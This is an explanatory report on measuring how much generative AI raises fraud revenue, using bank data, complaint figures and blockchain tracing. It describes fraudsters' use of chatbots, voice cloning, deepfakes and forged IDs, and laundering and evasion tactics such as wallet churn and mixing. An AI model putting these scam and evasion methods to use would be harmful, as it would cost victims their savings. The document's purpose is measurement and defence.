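# Measuring how much generative AI adds to fraud, using financial records

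## Fraud, generative AI and the records that payments leave

Online fraud means taking money by deception over the internet or by telephone. Fraudsters increasingly use generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. They use chatbots to write messages, voice-cloning tools to imitate a relative or a manager, and face-swapping tools to appear as someone else on live video calls. The money they take leaves records at banks, in the reports that victims file and, when it is taken in cryptocurrency, on public ledgers. It is not yet known whether those records can show how much more money fraudsters take because of AI.

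Analysts can use financial records to measure some of the revenue from fraud, in places rather well, but the figures published so far do not isolate what AI adds. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence on risks from general-purpose AI, finds that reported incidents of AI-enabled crime in general are rising, but that there is too little systematic data on their frequency and harm to tell how far AI raises the overall risk. Data are scarce partly because people and companies hesitate to report AI-enabled fraud, out of embarrassment or fear of further harm.

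### Frauds that need the victim's cooperation

Banks classify fraud by who ordered the payment. UK Finance, the trade body for British banks, compiles its *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026) from its members' returns. The report defines unauthorised fraud as a payment that a third party makes without the account holder's consent, most often with stolen card details. In authorised fraud, a criminal tricks the account holder into making the payment. Bankers call this authorised push payment (APP) fraud.

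British banks recorded 3.81 million cases of unauthorised fraud in 2025, with losses of £703.4 million, or about £184 a case. They recorded only 248,070 cases of authorised fraud, but these led to losses of £576.4 million, or about £2,300 a case. The gap in total losses narrowed in the first half of 2026, when authorised losses rose 22% on a year earlier to £316 million and unauthorised losses fell 2% to £343.5 million, according to the trade body's figures in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

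Generative AI matters most for authorised fraud, because the criminal has to persuade somebody. But some fraud recorded as unauthorised also depends on persuasion. UK Finance reports that criminals now talk cardholders into giving up the one-time passcodes that protect online payments, then spend the money themselves. The bank records the loss as unauthorised. Banks have also told Open Banking (2026), the body behind the British system for paying through third-party apps, that newer scams increasingly blur the distinction between authorised and unauthorised fraud. An analyst who looks only at authorised losses will therefore miss some of the deception.

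Three families of fraud account for most of the interest in AI. Investment scams cause the largest losses. The criminal offers a fake fund or trading platform, often after weeks of friendly or romantic conversation. This long version is called romance baiting or, in the trade, "pig butchering", because the scammer fattens the victim up before taking everything. *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven* (Burns Koven, 2025) describes these as scams that build a relationship with a person and then convince them to invest in a fraudulent opportunity. Burns Koven heads cyber threat intelligence at Chainalysis, which sells blockchain-tracing software. In ordinary romance scams, the scammer offers no investment and instead asks for help with a visa or a hospital bill. British victims of romance scams make 9.7 payments per case on average, more than in any other type of fraud that UK Finance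 tracks.

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which draws on complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, puts American losses to investment fraud at $8.6 billion in 2025, including $7.2 billion from cryptocurrency investment scams. Organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of these cryptocurrency scams, using trafficked people as forced labour. This matters when estimating what AI adds, because the alternative to a chatbot in these operations is often a coerced worker whom the gang barely pays.

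Impersonation scams work faster. A caller claims to be from the victim's bank or the police, says the victim's account is under attack, and tells the victim to move the money to a "safe account" that the caller controls. Other scammers pretend to be from a tax office or to be a grandchild in trouble.

Business email compromise uses the same trick against companies. The criminal breaks into or imitates an email account, poses as the chief executive or a supplier, and asks for an urgent transfer or announces new bank details. Cases are few but large. The FBI counted 24,768 complaints in 2025, with losses of $3.0 billion, or about $123,000 each. UK Finance reports roughly the same crimes under two headings, "CEO fraud" and "invoice and mandate scams".

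Another type is the purchase scam, in which the buyer pays for goods that never arrive. Purchase scams made up 71% of British authorised cases in 2025 but, at £671 per case, only about a fifth of the losses. Which types of fraud appear most important can therefore depend on whether one counts victims or money lost.

### One payment, from a bank account to cash

Ruth, an invented victim, lives in Ohio and keeps her savings at a local bank. A stranger texts her, apparently by mistake, and they fall into conversation on a messaging app. After a month the stranger mentions a trading platform. Ruth puts in $1,000 and watches it grow on the screen, so she adds $14,000. When she tries to withdraw, the platform demands $3,000 in "tax", which she pays, and then the stranger and the platform vanish. The FBI describes the same sequence in real cases, including the fake taxes.

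Ruth's bank cannot send cryptocurrency, so the scammer coaches her through opening an account at an exchange, a company that swaps ordinary money for cryptocurrency and holds it for its customers. The exchange checks her driving licence, and she transfers her dollars to it. She then buys USDT, a stablecoin issued by the company Tether. A stablecoin is a digital token whose issuer promises to keep it worth one dollar. Over the three payments, her $18,000 becomes 17,820 USDT after a 1% fee.

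Next the scammer gives her an address to send it to, which is a long string of letters and digits that can receive and hold cryptocurrency. An address works like an account number with no name attached, and anyone can create thousands for free without showing identification. Whoever knows the secret key to an address can spend what it holds.

Ruth tells the exchange to withdraw her tokens to the scammer's address. This creates a transaction, which is an entry on the blockchain that records the amount moved, the sending and receiving addresses, and the time. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers maintain together. Anyone can read it, but no one can change an old entry unnoticed or reverse a payment.

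Other people are paying into that address too. Suppose it receives 240,000 USDT in the same month. Anyone who learns of Ruth's payment can look up the address and find all the other payments, including those from people who never complained. Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a Senate committee that a single known payment can often lead to hundreds of other victims' payments. Estimates of scam revenue on a blockchain usually begin the same way.

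The scammers then have to turn the tokens into spendable money. They pass the tokens through further addresses and sell them, either at an exchange abroad or to a laundering network that pays out in local currency. According to Burns Koven, centralised exchanges have been the main destination in recent years, but Chinese-language laundering networks are taking a growing share. *Testimony of Ari Redbord* (Redbord, 2025) describes a case traced by TRM Labs, another blockchain-analysis company. A fake video of Elon Musk led a victim to send bitcoin to an address whose funds went on mainly to a few large exchanges, chiefly MEXC.

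The records from Ruth's case end up in several hands.

| Step | What the record contains | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation and fake platform | Messages, phone number, web address, a balance that never existed | Ruth, the messaging company, the scammers |
| Bank to exchange | Three transfers totalling $18,000, with names and times | Ruth's bank, the exchange and its bank |
| Dollars into stablecoin | A purchase in the exchange's private books, tied to Ruth's identity | The exchange |
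| Exchange to scam address | 17,820 USDT, times and addresses, no names | Anyone who looks |
| Onward transfers | Amounts, times and addresses | Anyone who looks, until the tokens enter an exchange or a broker's pool |
| Cash-out | Account name, identity documents (perhaps forged), payout details | An exchange or laundering network, often abroad |
| Complaint | The loss as Ruth recalls it, plus any addresses she kept | The FBI's complaint centre, if she files |

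Nobody routinely sees the whole table. The public ledger shows the payment to the scammers but not Ruth's name. Exchanges usually pay withdrawals from shared addresses, so a reader can tell only that some customer of the exchange sent the money. Her bank knows who she is, but it sees her moving savings to her own account at a lawful business. American banks and exchanges file suspicious activity reports with the government but, as Burns Koven points out, they cannot see the scam addresses in one another's reports. The gap is real, though Chainalysis has a reason to stress it because it sells a way to address it.

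The issuer of a stablecoin can also freeze tokens wherever they are held. Tether froze about $225 million in USDT in 2023, after an investigation with the exchange OKX and the US Department of Justice into a trafficking syndicate that ran romance scams. A freeze complicates measurement because the scammers received the money on the ledger but could not spend it.

Some scammers send victims to a cryptocurrency ATM, a kiosk that takes cash and sends cryptocurrency to whatever address the customer scans. The FBI received 13,460 complaints involving such kiosks in 2025, with losses of $389 million. In those cases, the bank may only have a record of a cash withdrawal.

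Much fraud never involves cryptocurrency. In Britain, the Faster Payments system, which moves money between bank accounts almost instantly, carried £460.9 million of the £576.4 million in authorised losses that UK Finance recorded for 2025. Some of that money may later have been moved into cryptocurrency, as Ruth's was. The part that stayed in bank accounts left no public trail, so outsiders have to rely on the totals that banks choose to publish.

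### Where generative AI can enter

Fraudsters can use AI at almost any point before, during or after a payment. Redbord and the FBI between them describe these uses:

- To find victims, software agents collect names, jobs and interests from public profiles.
- For the first contact, language models write opening messages and phishing emails in dozens of languages.
- In long conversations, chatbots keep up thousands of exchanges at once, each worded differently, which is the part of romance baiting that otherwise takes rooms full of people.
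- For impersonation, criminals clone voices and swap faces. In early 2024 an employee of a multinational company in Hong Kong authorised a transfer of millions of dollars after a video meeting with what appeared to be the firm's executives.
- To get past identity checks, they buy forged documents. A service called OnlyFake has sold AI-made passports and driving licences for as little as $15, and some have passed the checks of banks and exchanges.
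- At the cash-out, agents could split and route funds automatically. Redbord says that some fraudsters have begun to coordinate laundering this way, but treats fully autonomous laundering as something still to come.

Fraud often combines human work with software. TRM's investigators found women in Cambodia advertising themselves to scam operations as "real face models", who appear on camera when a victim insists on a video call and may use a light face-altering filter. It would be hard to say whether such a fraud counts as AI-assisted, let alone how much of the money it took was due to the filter.

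The ledger entry for Ruth's payment of 17,820 USDT would be the same whether a chatbot had written all the messages or none of them. Financial records contain a direct sign of AI only when a fraudster pays for the tools in a traceable way. TRM traced one such operation, which sent money from victims of romance and investment scams directly to platforms selling AI-generated video. This is good evidence that the group bought the tools, but it doesn't show what the group would have earned without them. A gang that runs a free model on its own computers leaves no such payment to trace.

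Victims' reports offer another way in, but a victim can only report what they noticed. A good voice clone is one that nobody notices.

### Who wants the number

AI developers have to decide how much effort to put into blocking fraudulent use, and at what level of expected harm a model needs further safeguards. Governments that test models face much the same decision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a set of tests around romance scams, CEO impersonation and identity theft. Its paper *An evaluation framework for AI misuse in fraud and cybercrime* explains that real cases are a poor guide by themselves because fraudsters hide what they do, and reports do not always specify which model they used or how well existing defences held up. Laboratory tests can reveal what help a model gives, but only something like a financial record can show whether fraudsters made money from it.

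For banks and their regulators, how much generative AI adds to fraud bears on who pays for the losses. Since October 2024 British payment firms have had to reimburse many victims of authorised fraud, on domestic payments of up to £85,000, and in the first year they returned 88% of the losses that the rules cover. UK Finance argues that technology and telecoms companies should share the cost because 66% of authorised cases begin online. Its members would gain from that, which is a reason to treat its argument with some care. A sound estimate of what AI adds would inform the debate, and might extend it to the companies that make the models. It would also help a bank choose between spending on better identity checks, which catch forged documents, and on warnings to customers, which may interrupt a persuasive scam call.

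Police have to choose whether to target the compounds, the launderers or the vendors who sell face-swapping software to both. Shutting down a vendor achieves little if its customers would have earned nearly as much without the software.

These users need different figures. A developer needs to know how much its own model adds to fraud, given that criminals could switch to a rival's. A bank cares about its customers' total losses, whichever model the criminals used. A detective may want to know how much a single gang took.

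## Defining the quantity to be measured

Uplift is what fraudsters took in a given period minus what they would have taken in the same period without the AI tools. It can be written as U = R − R₀, where R is actual revenue and R₀ is counterfactual revenue. An analyst can estimate R from records, but nobody can observe R₀, so every estimate of uplift depends on an argument about what R₀ would have been.

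In the counterfactual year, fraudsters have no generative AI and rely more on telephones, bulk email, hired writers and photo-editing software. Banks keep the AI they use to spot suspicious payments, because the aim is to measure what fraudsters' use of AI adds to fraud. Even so, a bank that tightened its identity checks because of deepfakes might have had looser ones in the counterfactual year, which would raise R₀ and lower the uplift. An analyst can hold defences fixed or let them respond to the change in fraudsters' tools, but should state which.

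### Five sums that are easily confused

Suppose fraudsters in a country take $100 million in a year. Operations that use AI take $50 million of that, and would have taken $40 million without AI.

| Quantity | Invented value ($ million) | How it arises |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue of frauds in which AI was used | 50 | Everything the AI-using operations took |
| Revenue caused by AI | 10 | 50, less the 40 they would have taken anyway |
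| Revenue caused by one new model | 1 | Without the new model, its users would have fallen back on older tools and taken 1 less |
| Extra profit for criminals | 13 | 10 more in revenue and 4 less in wages, minus 1 for software |
| Extra harm to victims and others | 15 | 10 more in losses, plus 5 in fees, investigations and new checks, with distress left out |

Somebody who adds up every scam with a deepfake or a chatbot in it arrives at 50, which is five times what AI added.

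Profit differs from revenue because gangs pay for workers, stolen data, web hosting and laundering. A freeze on stolen stablecoins cuts profit but not revenue. Harm also differs from revenue. Ruth, the invented victim, lost slightly more than the scammers received because the exchange kept a fee. If her bank had reimbursed her, the bank would have borne the loss and the scammers' revenue would have stayed the same.

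The UK Ministry of Defence requested *Measuring the Cost of Cybercrime*, by Anderson, Barton and colleagues, after sceptics complained that earlier studies had exaggerated the problem. The paper separates direct, indirect and defence costs. A bank's spending on fraud prevention is a real cost, but none of it goes to criminals, so a total that includes it can't show how much criminals earn from fraud.

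Revenue is the closest of the five quantities to what payment records contain. An analyst would need the gang's own accounts to measure profit, and the accounts of victims and banks to measure harm.

### From a multiplier to an amount

Let p be the share of total revenue R that AI-using operations earn, and m their revenue multiplier. These operations earn R × p. By the definition of m, they would have earned R × p / m without AI. The difference is the amount attributable to AI:

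R × p − R × p / m = R × p × (1 − 1/m)

With R = 100, p = 0.5 and m = 1.25, this gives 100 × 0.5 × (1 − 0.8) = 10. The 25% is an increase on the 40 that the operations would have earned without AI, so taking 25% of the 50 they earned with it would give too high a figure, 12.5. A multiplier of 2 would give 25, and a multiplier of 10 would give 45. For any m, the answer cannot exceed 50, the whole revenue of the operations that use AI.

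Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of a disease caused by an exposure such as smoking. *Bias assessment and correction for Levin's population attributable fraction* (Ferguson, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) compares two versions. Miettinen's uses the share of sick people who were exposed, which corresponds to p. Levin's uses the share of the whole population that was exposed, and it generally gives the wrong answer when the exposed people were at higher or lower risk for other reasons.

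The corresponding mistake with fraud is to count gangs instead of money. Suppose the invented country has ten gangs. Two use AI and earn 25 each, and the other eight earn 6.25 each. The AI users are 20% of the gangs but take 50% of the money. With a share of 0.2 and a multiplier of 1.25, Levin's formula gives an AI contribution of about 4.8, when the correct figure is 10.

Estimating m from the same figures would be worse. Each AI user earns four times as much as each of the others, and a multiplier of 4 would attribute 37.5 to AI. But the two gangs would have earned 20 each without AI, so most of the gap would exist anyway. This selection effect applies to any raw ratio, including Chainalysis's comparison of scams whose operators bought AI tools with scams whose operators did not. Ferguson and colleagues' invented medical example has the same structure. People with high blood pressure have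 1.83 times the disease rate of everyone else, but they are also less active, and the ratio falls to 1.5 among people with the same level of activity.

The multiplier can also vary from gang to gang. Suppose one of the two AI users gained nothing from its tools, while the other earned 25 but would have earned 15 without them. Their multipliers are 1 and 1.67. Putting the plain average of 1.33 into the formula gives 12.5, but the true figure is still 10. The correct method is to average 1/m, weighting each gang by its actual revenue. That average is 0.8 here, which gives the correct 10.

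### Victims who would have lost the money anyway

The formula treats each operation as if it had its victims to itself. In practice fraudsters compete, and a victim can lose the same savings only once. Suppose that 3 of the extra 10 came from people who would otherwise have lost it that year to frauds that use no AI. In the counterfactual year the AI-using operations take 40 and everyone else takes 53, for a total of 93. Net uplift is then 100 − 93 = 7. In general:

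U = R × p × (1 − 1/m) − D

where D is displacement. A prosecutor building a case against the AI-using gangs has reason to care about the 10. A bank deciding how much to spend on defences needs the 7, because its customers would have lost the other 3 regardless.

Displacement is hard to estimate because payment records don't show which scams a victim would otherwise have lost money to. It also occurs between gangs that both use AI. A gang that adopts a chatbot may take victims from a rival that has one too, so a multiplier measured one gang at a time overstates how much fraud losses would fall if every gang lost its AI tools at once. D can be negative if fraudsters sell the names of people who have paid, because one successful AI-assisted scam then leads to further losses elsewhere.

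### Attempts, successes and new offenders

An operation's revenue is the number of attempts times the success rate times the average take per success. Suppose a gang approaches 1,000 people a year, succeeds with 2% of them and gets $5,000 from each success, making $100,000. With chatbots it approaches 2,000 people, but they are less promising targets, so the success rate falls to 1.5% and the average take to $4,500. Revenue rises to $135,000, a multiplier of 2 × 0.75 × 0.9 = 1.35, although the number of attempts has doubled.

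Different factors need different kinds of evidence. A laboratory test of a chatbot's persuasiveness can help estimate the success rate, but not how many people a gang would approach. A blockchain records victims' payments but not failed approaches, so it shows only the combined effect of the number of attempts and the success rate. Counting payments can also overstate the number of victims, since one victim may pay many times.

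*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks risk down in much the same way and adds a fourth factor, the number of offenders. It estimates each factor first without language models and then with them.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, distinguish "volume uplift" (more attacks), "efficacy uplift" (a higher chance of success) and "target uplift" (larger, richer or better-defended victims). They applied their method to nine types of cyberattack and found that no single factor dominated. The estimates come from experts and from language models standing in for them, and the researchers advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. The nine human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of offenders or the damage per attack, than about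 the chance of success. For fraud, payment records can help estimate the money taken per successful attempt, but they provide little information about how many people are trying.

A comparison of existing operations misses new offenders. Someone who takes up fraud because a chatbot can write the convincing English they couldn't has no earlier revenue to compare. All of that person's takings count as caused by AI, unless they would have joined another gang anyway. Suppose that total fraud revenue is 50, of which established gangs earned 45 and these newcomers earned 5. If AI multiplied the established gangs' revenue by 1.25, it added 9 to their revenue and 5 through the newcomers, or 14 before displacement. An analyst who measured 1.25 among established gangs and applied it to the whole 50 would report 10.

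### Cases that strain the definition

If a gang replaces its writers with a chatbot, its revenue might stay at 20 while its costs fall from 12 to 7 and its profit rises from 8 to 13. The multiplier is then 1 and the uplift is zero. Those figures are correct for revenue but are a poor measure of incentives. Higher profit can pay for expansion and attract rivals, so the effect on revenue may appear a year or two later. The saving is probably smaller in compounds that use forced labour.

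Translation is trickier. Suppose a gang uses AI to translate its script into Portuguese, which a human translator could have done for 1. If the Portuguese version brings in 6, the gang would presumably have hired the translator, so AI has saved it the fee and perhaps a few weeks. If it brings in only 0.5, hiring a translator would have lost money, so without AI there would have been no Portuguese scam and the entire 0.5 is uplift. Whether AI adds none of the revenue or all of it therefore depends on what the gang would have done without AI, not just on whether a human could have done the translation. AI will tend to add the most revenue in markets that were too small or too poor to be worth a person's time.

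Now suppose that without the fake trading platform, Ruth would have lost $5,000 to a caller posing as her bank. Displacement is then $5,000, and the net addition to fraud revenue is $18,000 minus $5,000, or $13,000. If the call would have come two years later, however, an estimate for the current year counts the full $18,000, and the $5,000 belongs in a later year's counterfactual. Annual estimates may therefore overstate the effect over a longer period, particularly if the same trusting people would eventually have fallen for another scam.

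Finally, every offender may come to use AI. Then p = 1, and with a multiplier m of 1.25 the formula attributes 20 of the 100 to AI. The quantity is still defined, but with no offenders left who don't use AI, analysts have to estimate m from experiments or from earlier years, when much else was different. By that stage an investigator learns about as much from knowing that a fraudster used AI as from knowing that he used a telephone, and it becomes more useful to ask what a better model adds.

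### Marginal risk and the choice of baseline

In AI policy, the risk that a new model adds is called marginal risk. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) applies the term to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It defines marginal risk as the increase in risk from misuse beyond what closed models or older technologies, such as web search, already pose. Kapoor and colleagues assessed seven studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. Hazell's 2023 study of spear-phishing (phishing tailored to a particular person) did not cover existing defences or give evidence of marginal risk. Defences matter because email filters can catch phishing messages whether a person or a model wrote them. An incomplete analysis is not necessarily flawed, as Kapoor and colleagues note, but it doesn't establish that the model increased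 the risk.

The marginal risk appears larger or smaller depending on the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines: what a human can do, the state of the world at an earlier date, the developer's own previous model, or a competitor's model.

It is reasonable to compare a new model with existing tools. An open-weight model adds minimal risk if it only reproduces capabilities that are cheap and available elsewhere, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). For example, a gang that already runs a good free chatbot gains little from a second one of the same quality. But Williams and colleagues point out that this reasoning applies to misuse only if offenders know about the existing model, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions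 questionable and the last unlikely to hold. Switching is probably easy for organised fraudsters, who constantly change phone numbers and payment addresses. The assumption that they gain nothing from using both models is weaker, since a gang might write its messages with one and clone voices with the other.

The main objection to this baseline is that small increments accumulate. If a regulator tolerates any model that raises fraud revenue by less than 5% over existing tools, five successive releases that each raise it by 4% would all pass, and revenue would end up 22% higher. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) calls this the "boiling frog" problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers don't consistently specify whether their baseline excludes modern AI, as the technology of 2023 would, or includes the riskiest models already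 available. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes comparing open-weight models with earlier open releases as a "slippery slope", because no developer can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

Another problem is that the effects of individual models may not add up to their combined effect. If two interchangeable models together add 10 to fraud revenue, removing both lowers revenue by 10, but removing only one changes nothing because fraudsters switch to the other. Each developer can therefore truthfully say that its own model added nothing. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who was employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine's operator can claim to have made no difference, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold every operator liable.

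Developers' policies contain both kinds of baseline, though for harms far more severe than ordinary fraud. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI says it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment and judge that overall risk would not meaningfully rise, and it would still keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) uses a fixed date in its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The threshold depends on whether a model can replace a scarce expert whom a team would have had to recruit if, for example, only the best AI models of 2023 were available.

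Fraud is easier to handle than those harms in one respect, because its losses recur every year and are measured in money. An analyst can report both what the newest model adds to existing tools and what all generative AI has added since a fixed date. In the invented country, these figures are 1 and 10. A regulator who sees only the first figure each year will not notice that the total has reached 10. The drawback of a fixed date is that each year it becomes harder to say what fraud would have looked like without the tools.

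## Measuring scam revenue on a blockchain

R, the amount fraudsters actually took, is the only part of the uplift formula that anyone can observe. On a public blockchain, an analyst can sometimes measure it payment by payment if they know which payments to count. *Cybercrime Bitcoin Revenue Estimations* (Gomez, van Liebergen and Caballero, 2023) surveys twelve earlier studies and sets out the steps that most published estimates follow. The analyst collects seed addresses, looks for other addresses with the same owner, removes deposits that did not come from victims and money counted twice, and converts the rest into dollars.

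### From one address to a total

Seeds come from victims' complaints, scam websites, spam emails and security companies' reports. Useful ones are scarce. Paquet-Clouston and colleagues, whose work is among the twelve studies, extracted 12,533 addresses from sextortion emails, which threaten to publish intimate images, but only 2% of the addresses had received any money. A wrong seed can also spoil an estimate. In one public dataset, the only address listed for a ransomware family called Razy turned out to be one that the FBI had used to seize funds from the Silk Road drug market. (Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until they pay.)

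The next step depends on how Bitcoin stores money. Someone who has received 0.4 bitcoin in one payment and 0.7 in another holds two separate sums, like two banknotes. To spend from either sum, they have to spend all of it and take back any change.

Suppose a victim reports sending 0.4 bitcoin to address A. Address B, unknown to the analyst, received 0.7 bitcoin from someone else. The scammer spends the money at both addresses in a single transaction, which sends 1.0 bitcoin to an exchange and, ignoring fees, returns 0.1 in change to a new address, C.

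Whoever made that transaction needed the secret keys to both A and B, so the analyst infers that one owner controls both. The 0.7 paid into B therefore counts as scam revenue, even though nobody who paid into B complained. This method, called multi-input clustering, can also link addresses indirectly. If B and D later appear together as inputs to another transaction, D joins the cluster.

Change-address heuristics are meant to add C as well. A common version applies to transactions with two recipients, one a new address and the other an old one, and treats the new address as the sender's change. That could correctly identify C here. But if the exchange had created a new deposit address for the scammer, and the scammer had taken the change back at A, the rule would wrongly assign the exchange's address to the scammer. When the exchange later moved that deposit along with thousands of others,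 multi-input clustering would add all of those customers' deposit addresses to the scam.

A single bad merge can therefore ruin a cluster. To repair such clusters, *Refining Heuristic-Based Bitcoin Address Clustering with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) proposes using a neural network to summarise how each address behaves, then arranging the addresses in a tree of nested groups, where a suspicious merge stands out. *Quality over Quantity* (2026), a paper on detecting illicit Bitcoin flows, describes a narrower method called KeyLinker, which joins addresses only when they derive from the same public key in different address formats. A shared key is strong evidence of common ownership, but the method finds only owners who reuse their keys.

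The next step is to filter out unrelated deposits. Some scammers give victims the deposit address of their own account at an exchange. The exchange holds the keys to that address, so clustering would bring in its other customers' deposits. The analyst should count only what arrived at that one address. If the criminals charged a known price over known dates, the analyst can also discard deposits that don't fit. This helps with ransomware, where gangs often demand a fixed sum, but is little use for romance baiting, where victims pay whatever the scammer can get out of them.

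In the example, if the cluster includes C, deposits to A, B and C add up to 0.4 + 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.2 bitcoin, but victims paid only 1.1. The extra 0.1 was counted twice, first when it arrived at A or B and again when it reached C. Dropping any deposit whose sender is already in the cluster prevents this double counting.

Finally, the analyst converts each deposit to dollars at the exchange rate on the day it arrived, because that value is closest to what the victim lost. The date matters a great deal for bitcoin. Gomez and colleagues found that the Locky ransomware took 15,397 bitcoin, worth $7.8 million when victims paid, while DarkSide took only 159 bitcoin, worth $9.1 million, because its victims paid years later, when bitcoin's price was much higher. Stablecoins largely avoid this problem. The 17,820 USDT that Ruth sent was worth about $17,820 on any date.

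### The same crime at $12,532 and $26 billion

Studies of the same criminals often report different revenue, and the reason is hard to identify when the studies start from different addresses (seeds) and stop at different dates. Gomez and colleagues built a tool that could reproduce the earlier methods, and ran 15 combinations of steps on fixed sets of seeds up to the same point in the blockchain. They began with CryptoLocker, a ransomware family whose revenue five earlier studies had estimated at between $310,000 and $1.1 million. They tried two seeds that two of those studies had used, then four seeds from another.

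| Steps applied | Estimate from two seeds | Estimate from four seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Direct deposits only | $12,532 | $11.4 million |
| Add multi-input clustering | $528,046 | $26.4 billion |
| Stop exchange wallets from expanding | $528,046 | $12.0 million |
| Also remove double counting | $520,238 | $5.5 million |
| Also keep only known ransom amounts and dates | $304,791 | $305,080 |

The two extra seeds caused the problem, because expanding them brought in more than 12 million addresses. One was an account at the exchange btc-e, and the other belonged to a huge false cluster. The researchers suspect that neither was connected to CryptoLocker, but could not prove it.

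Both sets of seeds lead to almost the same figure in the last row, but this agreement depends on knowing the ransom amounts and dates. An analyst of romance baiting wouldn't have equivalent information and would have to use the previous row, where the four-seed estimate is still more than ten times the two-seed one. The quality of the seeds therefore matters even more for fraud than it did here.

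The wider test used 30,424 published addresses, of which 8,816 had received money. The addresses covered six kinds of crime, including Ponzi schemes, fake exchanges and "giveaway" scams that promise to double whatever the victim sends. Failing to recognise seeds held at five exchanges raised the estimate for giveaway scams from $12.2 million to $6.1 billion. Removing double counting cut the bitcoin total across all six crimes by 76%. Change-address clustering put addresses from 91 of 141 criminal groups into one cluster of 543 million addresses, so Gomez and colleagues advise against using it.

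Multi-input clustering made fewer false links, but it added no addresses for 40% of the 141 groups. These groups had emptied each receiving address in a separate transaction, so no two addresses appeared together as inputs. The researchers think this was probably deliberate evasion, but a gang that cashed out each payment as it arrived would leave the same pattern.

Measuring how much revenue such gaps conceal requires a crime for which nearly every payment is visible. DeadBolt, a ransomware family that attacked network storage devices from January 2022, met that requirement. Two services that scan the internet had recorded its ransom notes on infected devices, and these notes yielded 4,997 payment addresses. Only 34 of the addresses had received a victim's payment, for a total of $63,077. Clustering added nothing because the gang had not yet moved the money.

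But DeadBolt also delivered its decryption keys through the blockchain. After a victim paid, the gang sent a tiny sum back to the payment address with the key attached. All the known deliveries came from two addresses. The researchers listed everything those two had sent and found 2,481 payment addresses, nearly all of them new. They then searched 15 months of Bitcoin transactions for others of the same form and found a third sending address, which led to 18 more payment addresses. The revenue estimate rose to $2.47 million, 39 times the original figure from the scanning services.

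Multiplying other estimates by 39 would be a mistake. DeadBolt gave nearly every victim a separate address, so each seed revealed very little. By contrast, the address that Ruth paid had received 240,000 USDT in a month from several people, and one complaint would be enough to find all of it. However, Gomez and colleagues expect coverage to be worse for most other groups, because no scanner detects their victims. The median group in their data had a single seed, and 14 groups had estimated revenues below $20, which reflects the limited seeds more than the gangs' actual earnings.

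### Stablecoins on Ethereum and Tron

These tests all used Bitcoin, but most of the fraud that tracing companies now see does not involve Bitcoin. In TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026), stablecoins account for about 84% of the money sent to verified frauds in 2025, up from about 70% the year before. Much stablecoin fraud runs on the Ethereum and Tron blockchains, which keep accounts differently from Bitcoin.

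On these chains an address has a running balance, like a bank account. Suppose Ruth's scammer holds 240,000 USDT at one address and 90,000 at another, and wants to send all of it to a broker. That ordinarily takes two transfers, each with a single sender. Multi-input clustering can't link the two addresses because no transaction shows that one person held both keys, and change-address heuristics can't link them because the transfers produce no change.

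Analysts have to rely on weaker clues that addresses belong to the same scammer. A scammer may use one wallet to fund the transaction fees of many receiving addresses, or empty them all into one collecting address. But the wallet may belong to an exchange, and the collecting address to a broker who serves a dozen gangs, so a rule that groups addresses because they deal with the same party will often group those of unrelated people. The risk is considerable on Tron. *Decoding TRON* (2025), which extracted 1.75 billion USDT transfers from that blockchain, found that exchanges made up most of the 50 largest holders.

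Gomez and colleagues recommend that, for blockchains other than Bitcoin, analysts add up direct deposits to the seeds on each chain separately, excluding transfers between seeds. The total will be too low when there are few seeds, but a single false link will not inflate it to billions.

Token blockchains also contain deposits that are not money. In an address-poisoning scam, the criminal adds a transfer to the victim's payment history, from or to an address that resembles one the victim uses, hoping the victim will copy it when making a later payment. Many of these transfers use counterfeit tokens. *The Anatomy of Address Poisoning on Ethereum* (2026) counts 37.7 million transfers of fake tokens, most of them imitations of USDT, and 14.8 million transfers of genuine ones. A counterfeit token can carry the name USDT and display any amount, so an analyst who identifies tokens by name, rather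 than by the contract that issued them, could mistakenly count millions of dollars in payments.

### Hiding the payment and hiding where it went

Laundering doesn't change how much money criminals received. The ransomware group Akira has repeatedly changed how it launders money since 2023, and at one point sent all its proceeds through a single service that moves funds between blockchains. TRM Labs could still estimate Akira's 2025 revenue at $150 million because it knew which addresses victims had paid.

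A gang can hinder measurement more by hiding the payments themselves. It can give each victim a new address and share it only in a private chat. It can also ask for a bank transfer or for Monero, a cryptocurrency whose ledger conceals amounts and addresses. The common evasions affect an estimate in different ways.

**Wallet churn**, the switch from old wallets to new ones, lowers measured revenue because new victims pay into addresses the analyst has not yet found. TRM Labs reports that major scam organisations keep operating under enforcement pressure partly by rotating wallets, and that lists of known addresses soon become outdated. A sharp fall in receipts at known addresses suggests churn if complaints keep arriving and name new addresses. If complaints fall too, the gang may have shrunk.

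**Mixing**, which is meant to hide where money went, can raise measured revenue. In a CoinJoin, a common form of mixing on Bitcoin, strangers combine their payments in one transaction, so multi-input clustering would treat them all as a single owner. Money can also leave the gang's addresses, pass through a mixer and return to another of its addresses, where it looks like a new victim's payment. A cluster that suddenly grows and a transaction with many outputs of exactly the same size are both warning signs. Mixing lowers the estimate only when the analyst needs to follow the money forward to find more receiving addresses.

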